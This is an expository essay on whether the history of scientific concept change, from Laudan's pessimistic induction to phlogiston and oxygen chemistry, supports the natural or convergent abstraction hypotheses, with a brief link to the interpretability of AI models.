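# Scientific concept change as evidence for or against convergent abstractions

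## What it means for concepts to converge

Scientific concept change is the process by which scientists drop, keep, split or redefine the categories and quantities they use to describe the world. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. Physicists kept temperature while they changed their minds about what heat is. Biologists now use the word "gene" for several different things, and they have never agreed on one definition of a species. Philosophers have long argued over what this record implies about the truth of scientific theories. It also bears on whether different learners of the same world end up with the same concepts, a question that some artificial intelligence researchers have pursued since about 2021.

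Suppose minds more intelligent than humans developed science with no knowledge of human science. Would they have the concepts of temperature, gene and species? Nobody can run that experiment, and the answer may well differ from one concept to the next. The history of science is a partial substitute. Scientists have several times rebuilt their account of the same phenomena on new foundations, and one can check which of the old concepts survived.

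### The terms

A concept is a way of grouping or measuring things that a learner can apply to new cases. A child who has the concept of a cup will recognise a cup whose shape she has never seen.

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. John Wentworth, an independent researcher whose work started much of the current discussion, gives the example of a water bottle in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The bottle contains about 10^24 particles, but six numbers (three for position, three for orientation) are enough to pick it up and move it. A loose lid adds a few more. Most everyday concepts work this way. The word "cup", for example, conveys what the object is used for but not how it is glazed.

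An ontology is the set of things and quantities that a theory or model uses to describe the world. A football commentator's ontology includes players, passes and offside. A physicist could describe the same match using only masses and velocities, without the concept of offside.

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains how the observations are related. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die of unknown bias. A player sees only the rolls, but the bias explains why sixes come up unusually often. A player who knew the bias would learn nothing more about the next roll from the earlier ones.

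A world model is the internal description that a learner uses to predict its environment. People rely on one to cross a dark kitchen without hitting the table. Wentworth's minimal example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar even though its measurements of sugar concentration are very noisy. The number of phosphate groups on a sensor molecule at the cell's surface stays high while the concentration is rising and drops when it levels off. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists readily say that the cell models its surroundings, but they have no general method for reading that model off the chemistry. People who study neural networks have much the same problem.

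### Three rival claims

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the boldest answer to the question about the second science. A natural abstraction is one that different kinds of learner share because of how the world is structured. The argument for the hypothesis is that if the effects of most details fade over a short distance, learners elsewhere have reason to track only the few quantities whose effects persist. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long critical review of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. Noise swamps the effects of each hair's movement before they could reach the mouse in a predictable form, but the cat's position and direction have stable effects that matter to almost any creature nearby, whatever it wants. The idea resembles the older philosophical notion of natural kinds, which are categories that match real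 divisions in the world rather than human conventions. Philosophers dispute whether artefacts such as cars can be natural kinds, but the hypothesis can include them, and Chan, Lang and Jenner think a car is probably as natural an abstraction as a tree.

The hypothesis does not require every learner to have every natural abstraction. Islanders near the equator who have never met snow will lack the concept, which is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. But under the hypothesis, learners choose their abstractions from a roughly discrete set, so two minds that both have a concept of trees have the same one. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a rotating gear. One learner might track its speed and another its temperature. A learner could in principle track a weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights would give an endless family of abstractions, each keeping slightly different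 information. The hypothesis rules out learners being spread along such a family.

This prediction is demanding for successive theories, because a concept that summarised its domain well should appear in every later theory of that domain, or at least be recoverable from it, however strange the later theory's basic ingredients. Concepts that disappear should turn out to have been poor summaries. The second science would have the concept of temperature, and if genes and species are natural abstractions, it would also have those concepts once it studied life on Earth.

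*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, defends a weaker claim based on a model from biology. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors but much the same shape, because all of them had to move fast through water without using too much energy. The shape also depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one and look nothing like a shark. On this model, a convergent abstraction is one that different learners reach when they face similar data and pressures. They may no longer agree if the data, the learner's design or the task changes.

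The post's best evidence comes from image classifiers. They label ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but a faint pattern of noise designed to fool them can make them label an apple as a toaster when a person still sees an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same picture, and people could then make sense of the changes needed to fool them. For example, to make an elephant pass as a dinosaur, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. So the human-like concept of an elephant depended on a detail of the training set-up as well as on the pictures. This is good evidence that agreement on familiar cases can be shallow, but it does not clearly favour the weaker claim, since a defender of natural abstractions could say that the first classifiers had learned the wrong summary and the second had come closer to the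 right one.

If convergence depends on shared pressures, concepts should survive a change of theory as long as scientists keep similar instruments, work at similar scales and want similar things from their theories. Those concepts should become unreliable when research moves outside those conditions. By the same reasoning, the post expects alien visitors subject to the same physics to have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. It expects aliens who also lived at a human scale to have something like our concepts of liquids, containers and paths. Aliens would have concepts of apples, chairs and money only if they had studied Earth or human data.

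A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the convergent and natural abstraction hypotheses are hard to tell apart. Every learner gains from predicting well and from saving time and memory. If those two pressures are enough to produce agreement, convergent abstractions are the same as natural ones. The convergent hypothesis, which is the weaker claim, differs only where learners must also share something else, such as their senses or goals. This seems right, and it makes the dispute one of degree. Defending the natural abstraction hypothesis by adding conditions, such as similar senses, surroundings, memory limits and aims, also brings it close to the undisputed claim that identical learners agree.

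Pluralism is the view that several different classifications of the same domain can be equally legitimate. On this view, the user's purpose determines the classification. A botanist can correctly classify the tomato as a fruit while a cook correctly classifies it as a vegetable. A thought experiment from the debate over natural abstractions isolates the effect of purpose. Two programs play a game on the same six-by-six grid of black and white squares. They have the same amount of memory, which is too small to hold a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. One program scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the rim. The first program will come to divide the grid into top and bottom and the second into centre and rim, and neither division would help the other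 program score.

One reply to the pluralist is that if both programs played on the same board, each would have to predict the other and so would need both divisions. That is true, and it matters for any learner meant to understand people. But the divisions still come from the players' goals, as the pluralist said.

A pluralist therefore expects rival classifications to persist as long as people with different aims use them, even as data accumulates. The second science would divide organisms into the same species as human biology only if its biologists wanted the same things from a classification. The answer can differ between concepts, so temperature could be natural even if species are plural.

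### Same predictions, different insides

Two learners who predict everything equally well have not necessarily found the same things. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) explained why in *Word and Object*. He described two men who have both learned to call the right things red, although one of them cannot tell red from green by colour alone. The man with normal vision relies on the effect of red light on his eye. The colour-blind man has painstakingly learned combinations of brightness, shape and setting that include sunsets and exclude grass. Quine compared speakers of one language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, whose outlines match although the twigs and branches inside run differently in each.

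Quine's radical conclusion from such cases was the indeterminacy of translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* defines it as the thesis that a sentence or term always has alternative translations and that nothing objective in the world can decide between them. In Quine's example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by. The word may mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", since wherever there is one there is the other.

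Wentworth and Lorell extend the point from speakers to models. Two models can agree on every testable prediction but have quite different latent variables. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the extreme case of a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out. The system could behave optimally even though an observer who looked at its internals would find only noise.

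So convergence needs a reason beyond accurate prediction, and Wentworth's first evidence for one comes from how babies learn words. There are 2^(2^n) ways to sort all n-bit pictures into "apple" and "not apple". Singling out one of them from labels alone takes about 2^n labelled pictures, and for a realistic picture n is a million or more. Babies need only one or two. They must therefore already have a short list of things a word might mean, either innate or learned from what they see. This is a strong argument that the list is short, but a much weaker one that the world determines what is on it, because the baby and the parent who says "apple" have the same kind of brain, and all three rival claims allow agreement between learners that similar.

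### Why theory change is a test

Scientists working with an old theory and those working with its successor are two learners with overlapping data. The successor has to account for most of what the old theory got right, usually with a different ontology. Wentworth and Lorell partly frame their problem this way, asking when the concepts of one scientific theory are guaranteed to carry over to the next. They cite general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. Their formal set-up has two agents who agree about some observations and may disagree about others. This suits the historical case, since a new theory that agreed with the old one everywhere would add little.

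The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that favour the survival of concepts. Einstein had read Newton's physics, so a concept may survive because the second learner took it from the first. All the learners were also human, with human senses and human-designed instruments. *An Ontology of Representations*, a LessWrong essay sceptical of strong convergence claims, applies this objection to AI systems: a dataset that pooled satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would still record the world as people have chosen to measure it. The survival of a concept is therefore weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis over its convergent rival, because both predict it. If a concept worked well and then disappeared without trace, while scientists' senses and aims stayed the same, that would be evidence against both.

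AI researchers care whether concepts carry over from an old theory to a new one because a person examining a more capable model is like someone who holds the old theory and inspects the new one. If concepts carry over, people can hope to find their own concepts inside the model and check what it represents about a tree, a bridge or a human being. If they do not, a model could pass every test while its internal categories differ from human ones in untested cases. Researchers have compared large models directly, but EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes how a team at the Swiss university has asked what the similarity scores mean.

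### Four questions for every case

Whether a concept survived is too vague a question to answer from the historical record. Four narrower questions can have different answers for the same concept, as they do for mass, which passed from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's.

**Was the word kept?** Physicists kept the word "mass". This question is the easiest to answer and the least informative, because scientists keep words out of habit. For example, physicists kept using the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for something that cannot be cut, after they had split atoms.

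**Did the old term pick out something that the new theory also contains?** Philosophers call the relation between a term and what it picks out "reference." Newtonian mass is the same for every observer, and the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole. In relativity, relativistic mass varies with the observer's motion. Rest mass does not vary, but the rest masses of the parts need not add up to that of the whole. It is not obvious which of these, if either, Newton was referring to. *An Ontology of Representations* recounts the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's 1962 argument that a term takes its meaning from the theory around it, so "mass" has different meanings in Newton and Einstein.

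**Did the relations between measured quantities survive?** Newton's momentum is mass times velocity, mv. Einstein's is γmv, where m is the rest mass, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, and at that speed γ exceeds 1 by five parts in a billion. Newton's relation holds very nearly at low speeds but fails near the speed of light.

**Can the old concept be computed from the new theory?** A physicist who knows only relativity can work out, within a stated margin, what a Newtonian would measure as the mass of a slow body, and at what speeds the Newtonian will go wrong. Even textbook successes need such a margin. Under Galileo's law of free fall, bodies near the ground accelerate at a constant rate, but under Newton's law of gravity the acceleration grows as a body nears the Earth's centre, so the two laws strictly contradict each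 other. Over a fall of 100 metres the acceleration changes by about three parts in 100,000, which nobody in Galileo's day could have noticed.

A yes to this last question can also mean little, because a quantity may be computable from a model whose users have no need for it. A complete record of a football match would let someone compute how many passes left-footed players made before half-time, but no theory of football needs that number. Wentworth and Lorell have proved that, under certain conditions, an old quantity must be computable from any rival model that explains the same observations. This does not mean that the rival model's users would ever compute it.

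## Choosing which theories to count: the pessimistic induction

The four questions apply to one concept at a time. Judging convergence in general requires many concepts, and the result depends heavily on which ones a historian picks. Phlogiston and the four humours of ancient medicine suggest that concepts rarely survive, while the atom, the cell and the electron suggest that they usually do. Philosophers of science have argued about this selection problem since the early 1980s. They were asking whether current theories are true rather than whether concepts converge, but much of what they worked out about sampling also applies to concepts.

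### The argument from success

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* defines scientific realism as the view that well-confirmed theories are approximately true and that the things they postulate exist. The best-known argument for it is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1975 when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) cites quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged matter interact, as an example of such success. The theory predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion, which would be an astonishing coincidence if it were wholly wrong about electrons.

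This kind of argument would also support convergence. If physicists predict well because their concepts match real divisions in the world, other successful learners should find the same divisions.

### Laudan's reply

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, split the argument into its premises and examined them one at a time. He granted that the advanced sciences succeed, in the sense that their theories predict well and help people intervene in nature. He thought the other premises were false or too vague to assess.

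One of these claims is that a theory will succeed if its central terms refer to things that exist. Eighteenth-century chemists had a theory of atoms, and atoms exist, but the theory was so unsuccessful that most chemists gave it up. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years, until geologists adopted a heavily modified version in the 1960s. A theory can refer to real things and still be wrong about most of their properties.

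The realist also needs the converse, that the central terms of a successful theory refer. Laudan's counterexamples were the ethers, invisible fluids that physicists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used to explain light, electricity and heat. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as a wave in an ether implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre, a startling prediction that turned out to be correct.

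Realists also assume that approximately true theories succeed, but Laudan objected that none of them had defined approximate truth well enough to show this. For example, if a theory counts as approximately true when it has more true consequences than false ones, every consequence tested so far could still be false.

Realists also assume that successful theories are approximately true. Against this Laudan gave his famous list of twelve theories that had once succeeded but whose central terms, by present lights, refer to nothing:

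- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy
- the humours in medicine
- effluvia as the cause of static electricity
- a geology built around a universal flood
- phlogiston
- caloric, a fluid of heat
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital forces in physiology
- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether
- circular inertia
- spontaneous generation

Laudan said he could extend the list indefinitely. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not. He offered no count to support the ratio.

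### Two arguments from one list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* distinguishes two ways of using such a list. One is the pessimistic induction, which argues that because most successful theories of the past were false, most successful theories of today are probably false. This argument needs a representative sample and something like Laudan's ratio.

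The counterexample argument needs only a handful of solid cases, however they were chosen. If some theories succeeded without being true, then success does not require truth, and the no-miracles argument loses its main premise. But this works only against a realist who claims that success always indicates truth. Most realists claim only that it usually does, and a few exceptions do not refute that. To challenge this weaker claim, a critic needs to know what proportion of successful theories were false, so it matters again how the theories were chosen.

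The induction also uses current theories to judge that past ones were false, and then concludes that current theories are probably false. Ruhmkorff (2014), in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, credits this objection to Jarrett Leplin. The usual repair is to assume that current theories are true and derive a contradiction. An induction about concepts avoids the problem, because a historian can check whether a later theory contains an earlier concept without deciding whether either theory is true.

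### False theories with surviving concepts

A theory's concepts can survive even if the theory is false. Before the 1960s, most geologists denied that continents move sideways, and Laudan himself used them as an example of scientists whose terms referred but whose theory was not even close to true. Geologists kept the concept of a continent when they gave up that theory. Similarly, Niels Bohr's early model of the atom was badly flawed, but physicists still use the concept of an electron.

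Eight of the twelve entries on Laudan's list name a substance, object or force that scientists no longer believe in. Three name a supposed process, and one names an event, the flood. But each theory also used many concepts that are not on the list. Astronomers who believed in crystalline spheres also had concepts of the eclipse, the year and the planet. The first two survived almost unchanged, while the concept of a planet survived but came to cover different things. Planets had been the stars that wander, which included the Sun, and became the bodies that circle the Sun, which include the Earth. So a theory that counts as one failure on Laudan's list would add several survivals and partial survivals to a list of concepts.

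The induction therefore bears on convergence only if we add a premise that most of the concepts that contributed to the predictions of successful past theories cannot be recovered from the later ones. Laudan's list does not establish this, but another of his arguments shows that some concepts must be lost. A theory cannot assign a value to a variable it does not contain. For example, ether theories allowed physicists to ask how dense the ether was, but relativity contains no such variable. Laudan concluded that the old theory cannot be a limiting case of the new one, since a true limiting case would require a value for every old variable. That standard suits a dispute about whole theories but is too strict for concepts, since physicists kept the wavelength of light even though they gave up the density of the ether.

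This also suggests that the losses are likely to be concentrated in a theory's basic entities, the things that make up the world according to the theory. The philosopher Mary Hesse observed in 1976 that these change most radically over time. A sample of basic entities will therefore show more losses than a sample of middle-sized concepts such as planet or wavelength. The natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly a claim about middle-sized concepts.

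### How rare truth distorts the count

Even if Laudan's ratio of six to one were correct, it would not show that success is a poor guide to truth, as the philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 theories are true, and that a true theory has a 95% chance of succeeding and a false one has a 5% chance. On average, 95 true theories and 45 of the 900 false ones would succeed, so about two thirds of the successful theories would be true.

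Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 are true. Success is just as good a test as before, but the result is very different.

| | 100 of 1,000 true | 10 of 1,000 true |
|---|---|---|
| True theories that succeed | 95 | 9.5 |
| False theories that succeed | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of successful theories that are true | 68% | 16% |

In the second case, successful false theories outnumber successful true ones by about five to one, close to Laudan's guess. This happens because true theories are rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, because most positive results will be false even if the test is good.

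The objection also counts against the realist's argument. Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument ignores the base rate, since a successful theory may still be probably false if true theories are rare enough. Magnus and Callender concluded that both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction fail. Nobody knows how many of the theories scientists have considered were true, and it is not clear how to count them. Magnus and Callender ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. They recommend arguing about whether particular things exist, such as atoms or neutrinos, based on the evidence for each.

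Realists have several replies. Devitt (2019), in *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, points out that the argument was meant to cover only well-established theories. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the comparison with disease assumes a theory has been drawn at random. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann (2018) give the most developed reply, which tries to estimate the base rate from a field's record of success. If at most 5% of false theories succeed, the share of theories that succeed can exceed the share that are true by at most five percentage points. In the first column of the table, 140 of the 1,000 theories (14%) succeed, so at least 9% must be true, and the actual figure is 10%.

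Florian Boge answered with an analogy. Even if a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece did fairly well, it would be odd to trust a newcomer merely because she too talked about the weather. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*, defends Dawid and Hartmann against this objection but admits that it is hard to say what counts as a theory, a success or a field. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks that any purely probabilistic version of the argument is unlikely to succeed. A more basic weakness of the reply is that it takes the 5% as given, whereas Laudan's examples were meant to show that false theories succeed more often than that.

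The raw survival rate of concepts is weak evidence of whether good ones last. Scientists have tried and dropped a great many concepts that nobody remembers. If good summaries of the world were rare to begin with, they might have survived reliably even if most of the concepts in successful old theories had disappeared.

### Attempts at a fair count

Moti Mizrahi has tried to replace hand-picked lists with random samples. For *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (Mizrahi, 2016), he searched Oxford dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accept 32 of them, have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and disagree about five, including superstrings and the multiverse. He then searched a publisher's database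 for journal articles containing "posit" and related words. A sample of 50 results from the life sciences contained 32 things that scientists now accept, and a sample of 50 from physics contained 42.

The method improves on picking famous failures, but its sources are biased towards concepts that survived. A modern chemistry dictionary mainly explains terms that chemists now use. The journal articles all date from 1982 or later, so they discuss what scientists have believed in since then. Mizrahi compares the 32 and the 42 with the twelve items on Laudan's list, but Laudan wrote that list to make a point, so its length doesn't measure how many concepts were abandoned. The entries are also not independent. Five of the 32 accepted dictionary entries (ion, ion pair, radical ion, counterion and ion atmosphere) depend on the single concept of an ion. Laudan's list has the same fault, since two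 of its entries are ethers.

Mizrahi also counted words in the journal archive JSTOR. "Oxygen" has become much more common since the 1800s while "phlogiston" has nearly disappeared, and since 1995 more than half of the physics articles in the archive each year have contained the word "field". But these counts show at most that scientists kept a word, since physicists also use "field" to mean an area of study, as in "the field of optics".

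Ludwig Fahrbach objects instead that lists like Laudan's are out of date. In *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change* (Fahrbach, 2009) and a later article, he argues that the number of papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries, so roughly half of all scientific work is less than 20 years old. Every theory on Laudan's list belongs to the first 5% of that work. Fahrbach adds that scientists have abandoned almost none of their best theories in the past 50 to 80 years, and he expects those theories to last.

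Brad Wray replied that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have argued the same way. When scientific output doubles steadily, most work is always recent, and most recent theories have not yet been rejected. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, says the strategy tacitly treats the present as privileged. Florian Müller added that later papers may achieve less than earlier ones, because basic results are easier to obtain than refinements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Wray that not every period is equally far from the truth. It would be strange to think general relativity as likely to be rejected as Aristotle's crystalline spheres. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, similarly argues that a pessimist must show why our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own.

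The growth argument gives some support to current theories, but little to convergence. We can tell whether a concept survives a change of theory only after the theory has changed. If a field has had few deep changes in the past 80 years, its newer concepts have hardly been tested in this way, however many papers use them.

### Stricter standards of success

Many realists have tried to shorten Laudan's list by restricting their claim to mature sciences. Laudan complained that they tended to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claim true by definition. He also noted that the ethers on his list came from nineteenth-century physics, which must count as mature if any science does.

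A better rule is to count only theories that have made novel predictions, meaning correct predictions of facts that nobody used in building the theory. This rule excludes the theory of the humours but includes Fresnel's theory of light, which predicted the bright spot. In 2002 Timothy Lyons drew up a new list of thirteen cases in which false assumptions apparently led to impressive predictions, and in 2013 Peter Vickers drew up one of twenty. Lyons's list includes John Dalton's atomic theory, August Kekulé's theory of the benzene molecule, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic law, Bohr's atom and Paul Dirac's equation for the electron.

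These cases are harder for a realist to explain than the crystalline spheres, but they are much easier to reconcile with convergence, because atoms, benzene rings, the periodic table and Bohr's energy levels are all still in the textbooks. As critics of realism have raised the standard of success, the false theories they cite have included more and more concepts that survive. This is some evidence that concepts which actually contribute to successful predictions tend to last, but it is weak because neither Lyons nor Vickers was trying to sample concepts.

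### Trusting only the working parts

In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed a more selective realism, arguing that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped to produce it. Kitcher distinguished working posits, which scientists actually use in their explanations, from presuppositional posits, which merely have to exist for the explanations to be true. Under Psillos's test, a hypothesis is essential to a prediction if the rest of the theory cannot yield the prediction without it and no other reasonable hypothesis available could replace it.

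Lyons objected that the second condition is irrelevant, because whether scientists could have used a different hypothesis has no bearing on whether they used this one. Vickers therefore suggested a simpler rule. If a hypothesis contributes to a successful prediction only because it implies a weaker claim, the weaker claim deserves the credit. Psillos had already treated caloric this way, arguing that the successful predictions did not need the assumption that heat is a substance. In effect, the rule credits an abstraction of the original hypothesis. Vickers worried that one could keep weakening the claim until only the mathematics remained.

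Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that realists find the working parts with hindsight. They know which parts survived, and they have a strong incentive to say that those parts did the work. He asks whether scientists could have identified them at the time, and gives three cases in which they could not:

- Maxwell insisted that energy could not travel between two bodies without a material medium to carry it.
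- Antoine Lavoisier, one of the founders of modern chemistry, found it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, subtle fluid.
- August Weismann, a nineteenth-century biologist, argued that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they could not develop differently. Biologists now know that almost all the cells in a body carry the same genes.

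If Maxwell could not tell which parts of his own theory were essential, physicists today may be no better at it.

Psillos replied that historians can identify what made a theory succeed without looking at what later replaced it. Einstein did so with Newton's theory of gravity. He accepted that it explained 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, credited this to Newton's law of attraction, and required his own theory to yield that law as a limiting case. This is a good example, but mechanics is unusual in having such explicit derivations. Stanford's evidence also has a sampling problem. He chose three scientists who misjudged their own theories, which shows that great scientists can do this but not how often they do.

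Hindsight is just as much of a problem when testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that the concepts which disappeared were poor summaries. If historians decide which concepts were poor summaries by checking which ones disappeared, no case can count against the hypothesis.

Another of Stanford's examples shows how easily a concept can seem to survive. In 1897 Francis Galton proposed that a child inherits half of its hereditary material from its parents, a quarter from its grandparents, an eighth from its great-grandparents and so on. Galton's fractions can be recovered from modern genetics as averages for a freely breeding population, but geneticists do not regard them as an important feature of inheritance.

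### Theories that nobody has thought of

In 2006 Stanford offered a different induction, about scientists rather than theories. Scientists often reach a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right rivals. But they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists proposed and that the earlier evidence supported just as well. Stanford infers that current theories probably also have good alternatives that no one has yet conceived.

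The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that unconceived theories are alarming only if they are radically different from current ones. If new theories usually keep much of what came before, the unconceived ones should too. So the new argument depends on the old question of how much of a theory survives when it is replaced.

For convergence, the problem is that two scientists may share a concept either because the world supplies it or because neither has thought of an alternative. Both explanations predict that the concept will survive as long as people of similar education and imagination do the science. Long survival under those conditions is therefore weaker evidence that the world supplies the concept than a shorter period in which someone seriously developed a rival and scientists returned to the old concept anyway.

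### Rules for a fair sample of concepts

A fairer test than any of these lists would follow six rules.

1. Count concepts at changes of theory. Mass in the move from Newton to Einstein is one trial. A concept that has never been through such a change does not belong in the total.
2. Draw the concepts at random from sources written before the change, such as the index of a standard textbook. Modern dictionaries leave out too many of the dead, and philosophers' lists leave out too many of the survivors.
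3. Judge how much work each concept did from the old derivations alone. Someone else should then judge whether it survived.
4. Count close relatives once, whether they are ions or ethers.
5. Include concepts that did little work, or that came from failed theories. If hard-working concepts survive much more often than idle ones, that supports convergence. If both survive equally often, scientists may simply be keeping what they are used to.
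6. Record partial survival, and note whether the scientists' instruments and aims changed along with the theory, since that affects how much a loss counts against convergence.

Phlogiston, the ether, temperature, the gene and species are not such a sample, because philosophers chose them as instructive examples. They can refute a claim about all concepts and show in detail how concepts survive or are lost, but not how often either happens.

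## Checking whether an abandoned term referred to anything: phlogiston

Phlogiston is the usual example of a scientific concept that vanished. Chemists relied on it for most of the eighteenth century and made some good predictions with it, but almost all had given it up by 1800. If it left no trace in modern chemistry, its loss would count against both the natural and the convergent abstraction hypotheses. Philosophers disagree about whether it left one, partly because they disagree about what it takes for a word to refer to something.

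### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) coined the name "phlogiston" from the Greek word for combustible. In his theory, everything that can burn contains phlogiston, and burning is the escape of phlogiston into the air. Charcoal leaves very little ash, so chemists took it to be rich in phlogiston. They thought metals contained phlogiston too. Strong heat turns most metals into a dull powder. Chemists called the powder a calx and the change calcination, and they regarded rusting as slow calcination. In the theory, a metal was therefore a compound of its calx and phlogiston. Smelting reversed calcination, as phlogiston passed from the hot charcoal into the ore and turned it into metal.

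In phlogiston theory, burning needed air to absorb the phlogiston it released. The English chemist Joseph Priestley explained that a candle in a sealed jar soon goes out because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. He thought a mouse in a sealed jar dies for the same reason, since breathing carries phlogiston out of the body. In 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that by his test was four to five times better than ordinary air. He decided that this gas, which we now call oxygen, was air without any phlogiston, and named it "dephlogisticated air".

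Phlogiston theory treated burning, rusting and breathing as the same process, and smelting as its reverse. This allowed chemists to predict what a substance would do in one setting from what it had done in another. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, pointed out that the theory also explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, since all metals were thought to contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no alternative explanation for this resemblance.

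The most striking prediction came in 1783. Priestley believed at the time that phlogiston was inflammable air, the gas we now call hydrogen, which metals give off when they dissolve in certain acids. If so, a calx heated in this gas should absorb it and become metal. He put lead calx in a jar of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with sunlight through a large lens. The calx turned into lead, and the water rose in the jar as the gas disappeared.

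### Lavoisier's account and the evidence from weight

In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier learned that metals gain weight when they calcine, which is hard to explain if they are losing an ingredient. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, reports that Lavoisier then burned phosphorus and sulphur in a glass over water, and found that they too became heavier while the volume of air in the glass shrank. Lavoisier first suggested that a burning body absorbs air as it releases phlogiston, but soon afterwards suggested that the absorbed air could explain the results without phlogiston.

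Most calces turn back into metal only when heated with charcoal, which makes it hard to tell what the calx itself gives off. Mercury calx needs only heat. In *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals*, Lavoisier reports heating about 31 grams of it in two ways. With charcoal, it gave off fixed air (carbon dioxide), which put out candles and killed animals within seconds. Without charcoal, it left about 28 grams of mercury and gave off about a litre and a half of a gas in which candles burned far more brightly than in ordinary air. Lavoisier attributed the missing weight to this gas. When he read the memoir in 1775, he said that metals absorb the whole of the air. In 1778 he changed this to the purest portion of the air, perhaps because of Priestley's work.

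Lavoisier named the gas oxygen, or "acid-former", because he thought all acids contained it. In his theory, substances combine with oxygen when they burn or calcine, breathing is a slow form of burning, and smelting removes oxygen from the ore.

Priestley could not say where the inflammable air had gone in his lead experiment. Henry Cavendish had ignited a mixture of inflammable and dephlogisticated air and obtained water, and Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases. On this account, the lead calx must have given its oxygen to the inflammable air, forming water that Priestley had not noticed because he was working over water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water. In 1785 Lavoisier gave a public demonstration in which he passed steam over red-hot iron filings. The iron took up the oxygen, the hydrogen escaped, and the weights balanced. He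 reported that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.89, so his was wrong in the second decimal place.

The evidence from weight was less decisive than textbooks suggest. A few chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, but most accepted that a metal absorbs something as it gives up its phlogiston. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, thinks Cavendish published the best version of this idea in 1784. Cavendish held that inflammable air was water with phlogiston added, and dephlogisticated air was water with phlogiston removed. In his account, a metal became heavier when it calcined because it lost phlogiston and gained water. He saw that adding dephlogisticated air to a body was therefore equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water, so he thought it would be very difficult to decide between the two theories by experiment.

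### The two vocabularies

*Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* (Schurz and Votsis 2014) compares how phlogiston and oxygen theorists analysed four main kinds of metal reaction. The table also includes burning and breathing.

| Process | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry | Where translation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning charcoal | Charcoal gives phlogiston to the air and leaves ash | Carbon combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide | Ash is what remains of the fuel in one account and an impurity in the other |
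| Calcining a metal | Metal loses phlogiston and leaves calx | Metal combines with oxygen | The metal is the compound in one account, the calx in the other |
| Dissolving a metal in acid | Metal gives off phlogiston as inflammable air, and its calx joins the acid | Metal takes the place of hydrogen in the acid | The gas comes from the metal in one account, from the acid in the other |
| Smelting with charcoal | Phlogiston passes from charcoal to calx | Oxygen passes from calx to carbon | Different substances move, in opposite directions |
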